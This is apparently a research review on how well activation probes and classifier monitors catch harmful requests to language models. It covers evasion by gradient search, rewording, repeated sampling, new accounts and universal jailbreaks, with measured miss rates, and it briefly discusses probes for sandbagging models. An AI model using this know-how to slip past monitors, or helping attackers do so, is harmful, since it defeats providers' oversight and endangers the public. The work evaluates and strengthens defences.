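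In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) tested attacks on seven language models. They found that the number of queries an attack needed was inversely proportional to the information each reply revealed. Attacks took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the model's answers, and about a hundred when the attacker also saw its scores for possible next tokens. None of the attacks targeted a latent-space monitor.

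Knowing w reduces how far an attacker must move a text's activations to reach a linear probe's boundary. Suppose the activations lie a distance of 2 from the boundary. A change of length 2 in the direction given by w reaches it. A change in a random direction has to be about √d times larger, because only about 1/√d of its length lies along w. For d = 4,096 the factor is 64, so the random change would need a length of about 128. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) gives precise versions of this result for linear classifiers.

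Partial knowledge helps an attacker a lot. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the result to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries curve only slightly. It also covers searches within a random subspace of m dimensions, where the factor falls to √(d/m). An attacker who could find the best direction within a random 100-dimensional subspace would face a factor of about 6 instead of 64.

These factors are only a rough guide to the effect of rewording text. Rewording a request changes the activations in ways that reflect the new meaning, rather than in a random direction, and a probe that works well is sensitive to meaning. Many rewordings may therefore raise or lower the score more than a random change would.

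### Why gradients help less with text

A gradient accurately predicts how a function changes only when the change in input is small. For example, the function z² − 4z has a slope of −4 at z = 0. If z rises to 0.1, the slope predicts a fall of 0.4, and the true fall is 0.39. If z rises to 5, the slope predicts a fall of 20, but the function rises by 5.

An attacker can change an image gradually by making each pixel slightly brighter or darker, recalculating the gradient, and repeating. Text can't be changed this gradually, because no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". The model converts each token into a vector before the first layer, so replacing a token swaps the whole vector for another. This is usually a large change, and gradients predict the effects of large changes less reliably than those of small ones. Attackers can still use the gradient to estimate the effect of a replacement,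 an approach that goes back at least to *HotFlip* (2017), which applied it to single characters.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how good such estimates are, though they weren't studying evasion. They were looking for short texts that strongly activate certain directions in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, to understand what those directions represent. They ranked possible token replacements by gradient, then checked which ones increased the activation. Among the candidates they tried, replacements near the top of the ranking were barely more likely to help than those further down. But the few very large improvements were concentrated near the top, so the gradient was useful despite being noisy.

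In the same study, gradients gave only a modest advantage. A gradient-based method found stronger activations than a gradient-free one for 56% of 486 directions, though the gradient-free method did slightly better in the last layers. Combining the two beat the gradient-based method on 70% of directions. The gradient-free method still needed the model's weights, because it measured the activation for every text it tried. An API user can't compute gradients or measure activations, and being unable to measure activations may well be the greater handicap.

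Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that automated gradient-based attacks on image classifiers outperformed people and consistently found the worst cases. Against language models, they consider this kind of search extremely inefficient and close to random, and they say the best attacks often come from human experts, who work without gradients. If they are right, white-box access helps less against language models than experience with image classifiers would suggest.

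However, part of the problem is specific to jailbreaks. Rando and colleagues point out that harmfulness can't be written as a formula, so automated attacks have to optimize crude substitutes, such as making the model begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. Because a probe's score can be calculated exactly, gradients could be more useful for lowering a monitor's score than for making a model comply, but evasion requires both. A failed gradient-based attack is also weak evidence that a defence is strong, because gradients can be misleading.

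### What full access has achieved, and at what cost

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known study of attackers with full access. Its attacks reduced the share of harmful exchanges that probes caught from 100% to 0%, while 90% of jailbreaks still succeeded. Some probe designs were harder to evade, though, and evasion made the model worse at a complex task, writing SQL database code. Results are also mixed when researchers train the model's own weights against a monitor. According to Wehner and Fritz, this training defeated standard linear probes in work by Gupta and Jenner (2025), but not probes based on attention or maxima.

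The full-access result is consistent with the idea that a model can't give detailed help with a dangerous task unless its activations reflect that task. A linear probe measures activations along a single direction, but a model can represent the same fact along several. When Ying and colleagues removed the four directions that best separated true from false statements across all their datasets, new probes could still separate them within each dataset by using other directions. Similarly, activations could contain information about harm while the probe's measurement, w·x, stays low.

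Probes can also fail without an attacker. The same team's probes, when trained on ordinary true and false statements, scored an AUROC of only about 0.55 on cases where the model had changed its answer to agree with the user; guessing would score 0.5. Probes trained on all the kinds of falsehood together did well on each kind. Broader training data might therefore remove some of the weaknesses that evasion exploits, though the study was about truthfulness and did not include an adversary searching for new weaknesses.

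The loss of performance on SQL suggests that a monitor can hinder an attacker even when it fails to flag anything. The effect probably varies with the request. One mistake can make a long program useless, while an attacker who needs only a short fact may lose nothing. The drop in SQL performance doesn't show how much worse an answer about chemistry would get.

### Does it matter that undetected harmful states exist?

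The full-access findings establish that a model can be in a state that yields a harmful answer and escapes the monitor, and that researchers with the weights can find such states in practice. They don't establish how much effort it would take to find one without the weights, which could be anything from a few prompts to more work than any attacker could manage.

Inputs that fool a classifier can exist but be too hard to find in practice. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, constructed a classification task in which every genuine input carries a digital signature, and the classifier rejects any input whose signature doesn't match. Slightly altered inputs that fool the classifier exist, but producing one requires forging a signature. An attacker with unlimited computing power could do that by trying every possibility, but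 one with realistic resources would have to break standard cryptography.

*Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018), an earlier paper, points the other way. It proves that if the n coordinates of an input are statistically independent and the classifier already makes some errors, an efficient algorithm can fool the classifier by changing only about √n coordinates. Neither theorem applies to a probe on a language model, because words in a sentence are far from independent and users' prompts don't carry cryptographic signatures. Garg and colleagues leave open whether practical tasks such as image recognition resemble their construction.

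Some people think the existence of inputs that evade a monitor is enough to make it insecure, because a public API has many attackers and they don't have to succeed quickly. Each attempt has some chance of success, search methods improve, and computing gets cheaper. Attackers can also share what they find. A million-dollar search is poor value for one person who wants one answer, but if ten thousand people reuse the result, it costs each of them a hundred dollars. On this view, someone will eventually publish a way past any defence with known holes.

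Almost all practical security works by making a successful attack harder to find. Encryption is useful, even though every encrypted message has a key that opens it, as long as finding the key takes more effort than the message is worth. A provider can also change the target during the search by closing accounts, retraining the probe or adding a second monitor, whereas an attacker who has downloaded a model can work on the same fixed target for as long as they like.

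Much of this disagreement depends on how long a discovery stays useful. If the provider notices an evasion and retrains the probe within days, the effort of finding it is spread across only a few users. If the evasion leaves no trace, or also works against the retrained probe, the argument from patience is much stronger. The monitor doesn't report the evasions it misses, so providers need another way to notice them.

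The comparison with encryption also makes probes seem more secure than the evidence supports. Cryptographers have tried and failed for decades to solve the mathematical problems behind their systems, and can often prove that breaking a system would mean solving one of them. Nobody has a comparable proof for a latent-space monitor. Estimates of how much searching it takes to evade one come only from the methods people have tried, and a better method could suddenly lower them. For an attacker who has only prompts, the relevant evidence is therefore how often monitors miss when skilled people and automated searches attack them through the API, and full-access results can't substitute for it.

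## How often do monitors miss when an attacker has only prompts?

In Google's study of probes for Gemini, Kramár and colleagues tested probes and text classifiers on requests for help with cyberattacks, both in plain wording and after a language model had reworded them. The probe they chose for further work missed 8.58% of the plain requests and 42.46% of the reworded ones. The rewording model had no access to gradients, weights or activations.

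### How Google tested its probes

The probes read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations as it processes a user's input. The team trained them on 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 ordinary short prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. For each probe design, they trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on a separate validation set. They chose the threshold on the same set, weighting errors to favour few false alarms.

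The validation set contained only ordinary short prompts and plain attacks, so no jailbreak or reworded request influenced the training or the threshold. The ordinary prompts in the test set were all about coding, a topic that none of the ordinary validation prompts covered. A provider launching a monitor is in a similar position, because it has to set a threshold before it knows what users and attackers will send.

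The team applied published jailbreaks to the plain attacks, which produced 17,108 prompts. Researchers originally found some of these jailbreaks using gradients on other models, so the 431 attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro reworded are a cleaner test of what prompting alone achieves. An automated rater compared each answer with the one that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. An attack counted as a success only if its answer was at least as harmful.

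| Monitor | Plain attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Reworded attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe (maximum over ten-token windows) | 8.58% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| Same design, maximum over single tokens | 8.12% | 3.58% | 22.97% | 0.5% | 1.85% |
| Attention probe, maximum over single tokens | 8.35% | 0.8% | 3.94% | 1.88% | 43.97% |
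| Averaged linear probe | 13.69% | 70.48% | 47.56% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier | 8.58% | 8.74% | 20.65% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as a text classifier | 16.01% | 10.64% | 33.87% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The selected probe missed 183 of the 431 reworded attacks. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about five percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap between plain and reworded attacks. But the margin doesn't account for differences between attackers. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and a current model might well be better at rewording.

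### Text classifiers miss too

Reworded attacks also got past the text classifiers, which were models prompted to judge whether a request was a cyberattack. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed one in five and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed one in three. Neither used a probe, so the weakness isn't limited to monitors that read activations.

Pro is the larger model but missed more attacks than Flash, probably because it flags less readily. It flagged 6.71% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks, while Flash flagged 14.09%. A text classifier that only outputs yes or no has no adjustable threshold, but it still has a tradeoff between missed attacks and false alarms.

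The selected probe missed 2.41% of known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.74%, possibly because many published jailbreaks leave the original request somewhere in the text, where a probe that takes maxima can still find its telltale words. The averaged linear probe dilutes those words and missed 70.48%. Rewording removes more of them, and the selected probe lost its advantage on reworded requests.

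All of these monitors judged only the user's input. Rewording can hide a request's purpose, but a useful answer still has to contain the harmful information. A monitor that also checks the answer, as Anthropic's does, might catch some of the attacks that Google's probe missed. Kramár and colleagues list probes on the model's output as future work.

### The price of missing fewer attacks

One probe in the table missed only 3.94% of the reworded attacks. It combines an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, with a maximum over single tokens. But it also flagged 43.97% of harmless long prompts, which were mostly large codebases, and 70.49% of harmless conversations about security. A provider could hardly use a monitor with so many false positives.

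Smaller improvements had smaller drawbacks. Taking the maximum over single tokens instead of ten-token windows reduced the selected design's miss rate on reworded attacks from 42.46% to 22.97%. False alarms rose only slightly on long prompts but nearly doubled on harmless security questions, from 6.71% to 12.75%. The team still preferred the ten-token version because the single-token version's results varied much more across random starting points.

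The five probes with the lowest overall error missed between 8% and 11% of plain attacks, but between 23% and 51% of reworded ones. A developer who tested only plain attacks would have seen little difference between the five.

The choice of threshold matters as much as the design. In an earlier version of the study, the team gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5 when choosing the threshold. With that weighting, the selected design flagged 0.21% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%, but missed 69.61% of reworded attacks. Its miss rate was 8 percentage points higher on plain attacks and 27 points higher on reworded ones than with a weight of 5, which suggests that many reworded attacks scored only just above the threshold chosen with the weight of 5.

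Anthropic's deployed system flagged even less of its traffic, 0.05%, though the rates aren't directly comparable because it screens for different dangers. Still, if Google had used its probe alone and allowed that few false alarms, it would probably have missed more than 70% of the reworded attacks. Google's team also tested a combination in which the probe decides cases with very high or very low scores and a language model reviews the rest. With Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewing about 8% of cases, the combination had a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty was large. The team still concludes that its techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

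### Does feedback help the attacker?

Each reworded attack in the main test had one attempt. Kramár and colleagues had originally built a more elaborate attacker, a language model with up to ten turns per request. After each turn, it received feedback on whether the attempt had evaded the monitor and whether Gemini's answer was harmful. An API customer gets less feedback, because a refusal by the model and a block by the monitor may look the same.

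The team ran this attacker 20 times on each of 100 requests. They also calculated how often it would have succeeded if it had ignored the feedback and repeated its first step the same number of times. Repetition did better for every number of turns above one. When the attacker could also see successes and failures from other runs, adapting beat repetition, but by a negligible margin. The team therefore dropped the extra turns. They later used an automated search to improve the attacker's instructions, which raised the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%.

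Hiding the monitor's verdicts would have made almost no difference for this attacker. A provider relying on silent flags to keep it from learning would therefore have gained little protection, although silent flags have other uses, such as identifying accounts to ban. But the result may show only that a 2025 language model made poor use of ten rounds of feedback. A stronger model, a skilled person or a much longer search might still learn from the same information.

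### Do other tests agree?

Aremu and colleagues measured miss rates on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, with four families of published attacks. In this part of their study, the attacks depended only on whether the model refused, not on any monitor's output. The researchers compared a probe with two openly available text classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, and set every threshold for a 1% false positive rate. The miss rates cover only requests that the model answered harmfully.

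| Attack family | Probe's AUROC | Missed by probe | Missed by Llama Guard | Missed by Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 33% | 64% | 61% |
| B | 0.95 | 62% | 66% | 39% |
| C | 0.87 | 75% | 90% | 88% |
| D | 0.87 | 86% | 85% | 77% |

These are higher miss rates than Google's, and again the text classifiers do no better overall than the probe. On family B, the probe missed 62% of the harmful answers even though its AUROC was 0.95. The team trained the probe on one public dataset, so a provider with broader data could probably do better. Their keyed monitor, which uses a secret direction in activation space, missed between 34% and 68% of the same attacks.

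Some other, similar tests of probes assume an attacker who can see more. *BASIS* (2026) uses two probes in sequence to detect malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Attacks tuned against the probes' scores weakened it, though the full system still blocked every attack in some settings. One of the two attack methods used no gradients, but both needed the scores, which ordinary customers never see.

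*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) proposed a probe that reads activations at the first few tokens of the model's answer. The paper reported that, on a Llama model, the probe caught 65% of attacks produced by a search for low probe scores, and that 30% still succeeded. In November 2026, Mitra added a note saying that errors in the evaluation code left the empirical results unsupported, so these figures aren't evidence for or against the method. Even if they were correct, they wouldn't describe a prompt-only attacker, because the search used the probe's scores.

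The paper's theoretical argument, which doesn't depend on those experiments, is that a defence that acts only when activations look unlike those of harmless prompts will miss any attack whose activations look harmless at the point where it checks. This is nearly true by definition. It is a reason to check the answer as well as the prompt, but it doesn't show how hard such attacks are to find.

Attacks with full access may exploit a different weakness from the one that rewording exposes. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), a gradient-based attack on a probe raised the probe's miss rate from 0% to 52.5%, but raised a separate text classifier's miss rate only from 37.5% to 40%. Google's reworded attacks, by contrast, were hard for both probes and text classifiers to detect. If this pattern holds more widely, adding a text classifier helps more against someone who has optimised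 an attack on the probe than against someone who has found a better wording. The two studies used different models and kinds of attack, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Why wording alone can move a score

A probe learns whatever distinguishes the harmful texts in its training data from the harmless ones. This may be the purpose of a request, the words people typically use for that purpose, or a mixture. Suppose u is 1 if a text contains telltale words and 0 otherwise, and v is 1 if its purpose is harmful and 0 otherwise. Probe A computes 4u + v − 3, probe B computes u + 4v − 3, and each applies σ to the result to get a score.

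| Text | u | v | Score from probe A | Score from probe B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded attack | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Everyday prompt | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Reworded attack | 0 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Expert's harmless question | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

If the training data contain only plainly worded attacks and everyday prompts, they give no reason to choose probe B over probe A. At a threshold of 0.5, both probes classify all such texts correctly. But probe A misses the reworded attack and flags the expert's question. An attacker who rewords a request for some other reason, such as to avoid a refusal, could evade probe A without knowing that it exists.

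Real probes seem to lie somewhere between A and B. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) measured how much probes for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), sycophancy and bias depend on text that gives the behaviour away. Filtering out that text, such as instructions in the system prompt or the model's written reasoning, reduced the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points on a 100-point scale.

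The paper also tested models trained to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. For bias, AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.74 before filtering. For sandbagging, it was 0.51, compared with 0.89. The sandbagging probe did barely better than guessing, so it had relied almost entirely on textual clues.

A model may sandbag without leaving any evidence in the text, but a user who wants harmful help can't remove all evidence of that purpose from a request. The request has to convey what the user wants, or the model can't give a useful answer. Rewording can still remove the particular kind of evidence that the probe learned to use.

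The same reliance on words causes false alarms. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) found that probes for chemical and biological weapons often depend on a few high-scoring tokens, and so flag harmless discussions that use the same technical terms. Adding harmless scientific text to the training data hadn't solved this. The paper's training method averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring windows of a text, so that one suspicious phrase isn't enough to trigger an alarm. At a false positive rate of 1%, the new probe caught about 36% more harmful exchanges than earlier probes of this type.

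That gain matters for evasion because a probe with fewer false alarms can use a lower threshold. But the tests used attacks that people had made against other defences or public datasets, and nobody tried to evade the new probe. Requiring several suspicious windows could also make the probe less sensitive to an exchange with only one short harmful passage.

He and colleagues also found evidence that probes can detect more than vocabulary. They tested models fine-tuned to communicate in simple ciphers, which leave hardly any ordinary words in the text. Probes trained on the original models, without any cipher examples, still separated harmful from harmless exchanges with an AUROC of about 0.99. A model trained to use a cipher apparently represents the meaning of encoded text in much the same way as that of plain text, so a probe can detect harmful content in both.

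Better training data can push a probe towards the second kind of behaviour. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found that probes for malicious instructions partly tracked how far a conversation had got and how much text the model had just read, which are unrelated to malice. When the training data included harmless runs of the same tasks and harmless texts that resembled attacks, most of this shortcut disappeared in applications the probes had seen in training. In new applications, false alarms still fell, but the number of attacks detected depended on the model and the threshold. The study didn't include attackers who adapt to the probe.

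### Training the model to ignore the wording

A developer can also change the model so that rewording has less effect on its activations. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, did this to make models refuse more reliably. Their training data pair each harmful request p with a reworded version p′. Training minimises

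L = Σ_ℓ Σ_t ‖h(p′)[ℓ, t] − h₀(p)[ℓ, t]‖²

where h is the activation in the model under training, h₀ is the activation in the original model, ℓ is the layer and t is the token. The sum covers only tokens that the two prompts share, typically about six that mark the end of the user's message and the start of the model's turn. If L is small, the model enters its answer in nearly the same state as if it had received the plain request, which it is more likely to refuse.

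The team tested this against an attacker that learned from the model's answers and an automated judge's scores but had no access to the model's gradients. They trained a new attacker for each model and defence. A request counted as broken if any of 40 attempts produced a harmful answer. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model to give the same written answers to plain and reworded requests, without constraining the activations.

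| Model | Requests broken, no added defence | After training on answers | After training on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% |

These attackers made about 1,800 practice attempts against each model before the test. Researchers with their own copy of a model can do this easily, but a customer would have to send the same attempts through a monitored account. The defence held up impressively against such persistent attackers, though Shah and colleagues acknowledge that attackers with access to gradients might still defeat it.

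It worked less well against malicious instructions hidden in other text. Attackers with eight attempts still succeeded in 37% of cases on GPT-OSS-20B, 59% on Qwen3-8B, and nearly all on Gemma-4-E4B. On GPT-OSS-20B, which of the two defences did better depended on the test. A fixed set of attacks succeeded 28% of the time after training on answers and 39% after training on activations. Attackers that had learned from feedback succeeded 57% and 37% of the time, respectively.

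None of these experiments involved a monitor, but they suggest that developers can make activations depend less on wording, at least for the first few tokens of an answer. A probe that reads those tokens might then give a reworded request nearly the same score as a plain one. The provider would have to retrain its probes for the altered model and check that the scores stay close for rewordings unlike those in the training data. The training also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 80.3% to 75.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 83.1% to 75.2% for GPT-OSS-20B.

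## What does trying many times achieve?

In Google's tests, an automated attacker gained more from repeating its first step than from adapting to feedback. Repetition requires no knowledge of the monitor, so any customer can try it. How well this works depends on how much the chance of success varies between requests, and on what the provider does after the monitor flags one.

### One request, many attempts

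Suppose each attempt at a request has the same probability p of getting a harmful answer past the monitor, and the attempts are independent. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success has the same form as the chance of a false alarm over many checks:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.001, the chance of at least one success is 1% after ten attempts, 9.5% after 100, 63% after 1,000 and 95% after 3,000. While the chance is small, it is close to N × p for N attempts, so doubling the attempts nearly doubles it.

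Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the effect of repeated sampling on five small open models without monitors. They sent each model 313 plainly worded harmful requests and sampled 10,000 answers to each. With one sample per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 samples, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1% to 27%.

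An automated judge labeled answers as harmful or harmless, and its mistakes also accumulate over repeated attempts. If it mislabeled one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, a set of 10,000 harmless answers would produce at least one apparent success 63% of the time. The figures for 10,000 samples may therefore be too high.

### Many requests, unequal chances

Requests differ in how likely they are to succeed, and this slows the growth of the average. For example, two invented sets of requests both have an average p of 0.001. In the uniform set, every request has p = 0.001. In the mixed set, a tenth of the requests have p = 0.0091 and the rest have p = 0.0001.

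| Attempts per request | Uniform set: requests that succeed | Mixed set: requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 67% |

In the mixed set, the easy requests succeed early and further attempts on them are wasted. Progress then depends on the hard ones.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows when this produces a power law. For each request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, N. Across a set of requests, the average failure rate shrinks as N^(−b) if the density of requests with very small p is proportional to p^(b−1). Data from attacks on several commercial models fitted this pattern. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every request succeeded within the number of attempts made, so there was no group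 of very hard requests to slow the fall in the average failure rate.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used a similar law to predict the results of long attacks from short ones. If a share A of requests has succeeded after n attempts each, they estimate the share after N attempts as

1 − (1 − A)(n/N)^α

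where α describes how common the hard requests are. They estimate it from the number of successes on each request. If A is 60% after 100 attempts and α = 0.5, the formula predicts 87% after 1,000.

The team tested this on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two models and two automated judges. Predictions of the success rate after 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which used each request's observed success rate directly, was off by 12.04 points because it assumed that a request with no successes in 100 attempts would never succeed. The actual success rates after 1,000 attempts ranged from 72% to 100%. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method did worse than another on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth, so a test with one attempt per request can mislead a provider about which attack is more dangerous.

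### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Providers have a related problem. They can test a model on thousands or millions of queries before release, but users will send billions. If query i produces a harmful answer with probability p_i, and each of n queries is sent once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n)

The few queries with the highest p_i often account for much of this risk, and the worst may be too rare to appear in a test.

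Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how bad those queries will be. They measure p for each test query, convert it to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), and rank the scores. They then plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed each one, fit a straight line, and extend it to rarer queries. This method relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. In this theory, the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three shapes, and the line is straight for one of them, the Gumbel.

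In practice, −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the query becomes ten times rarer. Suppose the worst query in 100 has p = 0.0001 and the worst in 1,000 has p = 0.001. Then −ln p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it keeps falling by a quarter each time, the forecasts are as follows.

| Rarity of the query | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001 | Test |
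| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.006 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 | Forecast |

A test of 1,000 queries would probably show no harmful answers here, but one query in a million is forecast to produce a harmful answer about 5% of the time when asked.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but is much lower than the probability of getting a harmful answer of any kind. They also assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt.

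The forecasts do worse when the test lacks a rare kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In their example, a prompt type that occurs once in a hundred million prompts would probably be absent from a test of a million but would appear about a hundred times in a deployment of ten billion. They also found that fine-tuning a model can make its worst failures easier to forecast, though this requires many examples of those kinds of failure.

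Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI forecast ordinary misbehaviour more directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they take real conversations with an older model, have the new model write the next reply, and count the bad replies. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, with a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 and a true rate of 35.2. They set the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of traffic. On a service that handles ten million exchanges a day, misbehaviour just below that threshold would happen about 300 times a day.

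Developers can also measure small probabilities with fewer samples if they have the model's weights. Angell and colleagues sample from an altered, less safe version of the model and correct for the alteration. If the altered version gives an answer 1,000 times as often as the original, they count each occurrence as a thousandth of a case. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) instead treats the target as a black box and estimates how often prompts make models, including two frontier models, consume extreme amounts of resources.

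These studies forecast bad answers, whether or not a monitor would flag them. A provider could use the same methods to test its monitor by defining p_i as the chance of a harmful answer that the monitor doesn't flag. A new type of jailbreak would be a rare kind of query missing from the test, so the forecast would probably be too low.

### When flags close accounts

So far, a failed attempt has cost the attacker nothing but time. Suppose instead that each attempt succeeds without a flag with probability p and draws a flag with probability q, and that the provider closes the account at the kth flag. Attempts that do neither change nothing, so they drop out of the calculation. Among the rest, the share that draw flags is q/(p + q). The attacker fails if the first k of these all draw flags, so the chance of success per account is

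1 − (q/(p + q))^k

For p = 0.001, q = 0.2 and k = 3, the fraction q/(p + q) is 0.995 and its cube is 0.985, so the chance of success is about 1.5%. Without any sanction, 1,000 attempts gave a 63% chance. The chance is lower here because an account that draws a flag on one attempt in five gets only about 15 attempts before its third flag, and 15 × 0.001 is 1.5%.

The table shows the chance of success per account for other values, with p still at 0.001.

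| Chance of a flag per attempt (q) | Closure at 1 flag | Closure at 3 flags | Closure at 10 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| 0.02 | 4.8% | 14% | 39% |

A provider can't close accounts at the first flag, because harmless users trigger flags too. Suppose the false positive rate is 0.05%, close to the overall flag rate in Anthropic's trial. A customer who sends 10,000 harmless exchanges would trigger five flags on average. That customer would have an 88% chance of triggering at least three, compared with 1.4% for a customer who sends 1,000. To avoid banning its most active customers, the provider has to review flags before acting on them or let old ones expire.

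### New accounts and related attempts

An attacker who loses an account may open another. If each account gives a 1.5% chance of success, the attacker needs 67 accounts for a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At about 15 attempts per account, that is roughly 1,000 attempts, the same number as without sanctions. Closing accounts makes attempts harder to get, but no less likely to succeed. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account and whether the provider recognises the same person.

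The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose one attack method in twenty works, with p = 0.02 on every attempt, and the others never work. The average p is still 0.001, but an attacker who picks one method and sticks to it has only a 5% chance of success in 1,000 attempts without sanctions, compared with 63% if the attempts were independent. If accounts are closed at three flags, the chance of success on the first account is 1.2%, and opening new accounts can't raise the total above 5% unless the attacker changes method.

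However, correlation between attempts helps the attacker after a success. Someone who has found a working method can expect it to keep succeeding about once in 50 attempts, and can share it with others. A universal jailbreak, which works on most requests in a domain, is therefore much more useful to an attacker than one lucky answer.

How well the result of one attempt predicts the next also depends on what the monitor reads. If it reads only the user's input, as Google's probes do, an identical prompt gets the same score every time, so repeating a flagged prompt is pointless. A monitor that reads the answer gets new text on each attempt and might eventually miss one. Rewording the prompt makes attempts less alike. Angell and colleagues had a language model produce 25 ordinary rewordings of each harmful request, and found that the probability of a harmful answer could change by several orders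 of magnitude depending on the wording.

Failed attempts that draw no flag also help the attacker, because they leave the account open. In the table, when the account closes at three flags, lowering q from 0.2 to 0.02 raises the chance of success from 1.5% to 14%. A better disguise can lower q and raise p at the same time. Suppose the account still closes at three flags, and the model gives a harmful answer to one attempt in ten, whether or not the probe flags it. Google's preferred probe misses 8.58% of plain attacks and 42.46% of reworded ones, so the chance of success per account would be 2.8% with plain attacks and 19% with reworded ones.

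These figures also depend on how quickly the provider closes the account. An automated attacker can send 1,000 attempts in much less than a day, so if the provider takes a day, the 63% figure is more realistic than 1.5%.

### FAR.AI's test of random attacks

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a large test of attacks that are not adjusted in response to the model's answers. The team ran the same 1,500 attacks against four flagship models through their commercial APIs. They assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random from 67 known components, which allow more than 100 million valid combinations. One experienced tester assembled the other 500 from the same components.

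The attacks carried requests for help in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. The team counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one domain. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and continued only if it worked on at least half. They then repeated this test with 24 other requests and ran the attacks that passed on all 72.

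| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

Expertise made a large difference for the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was 46% compared with 1.8%. The expert's attacks did best in the same domains as the random ones, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more reliably rather than found new ones. So p depends heavily on who is attacking, even without feedback.

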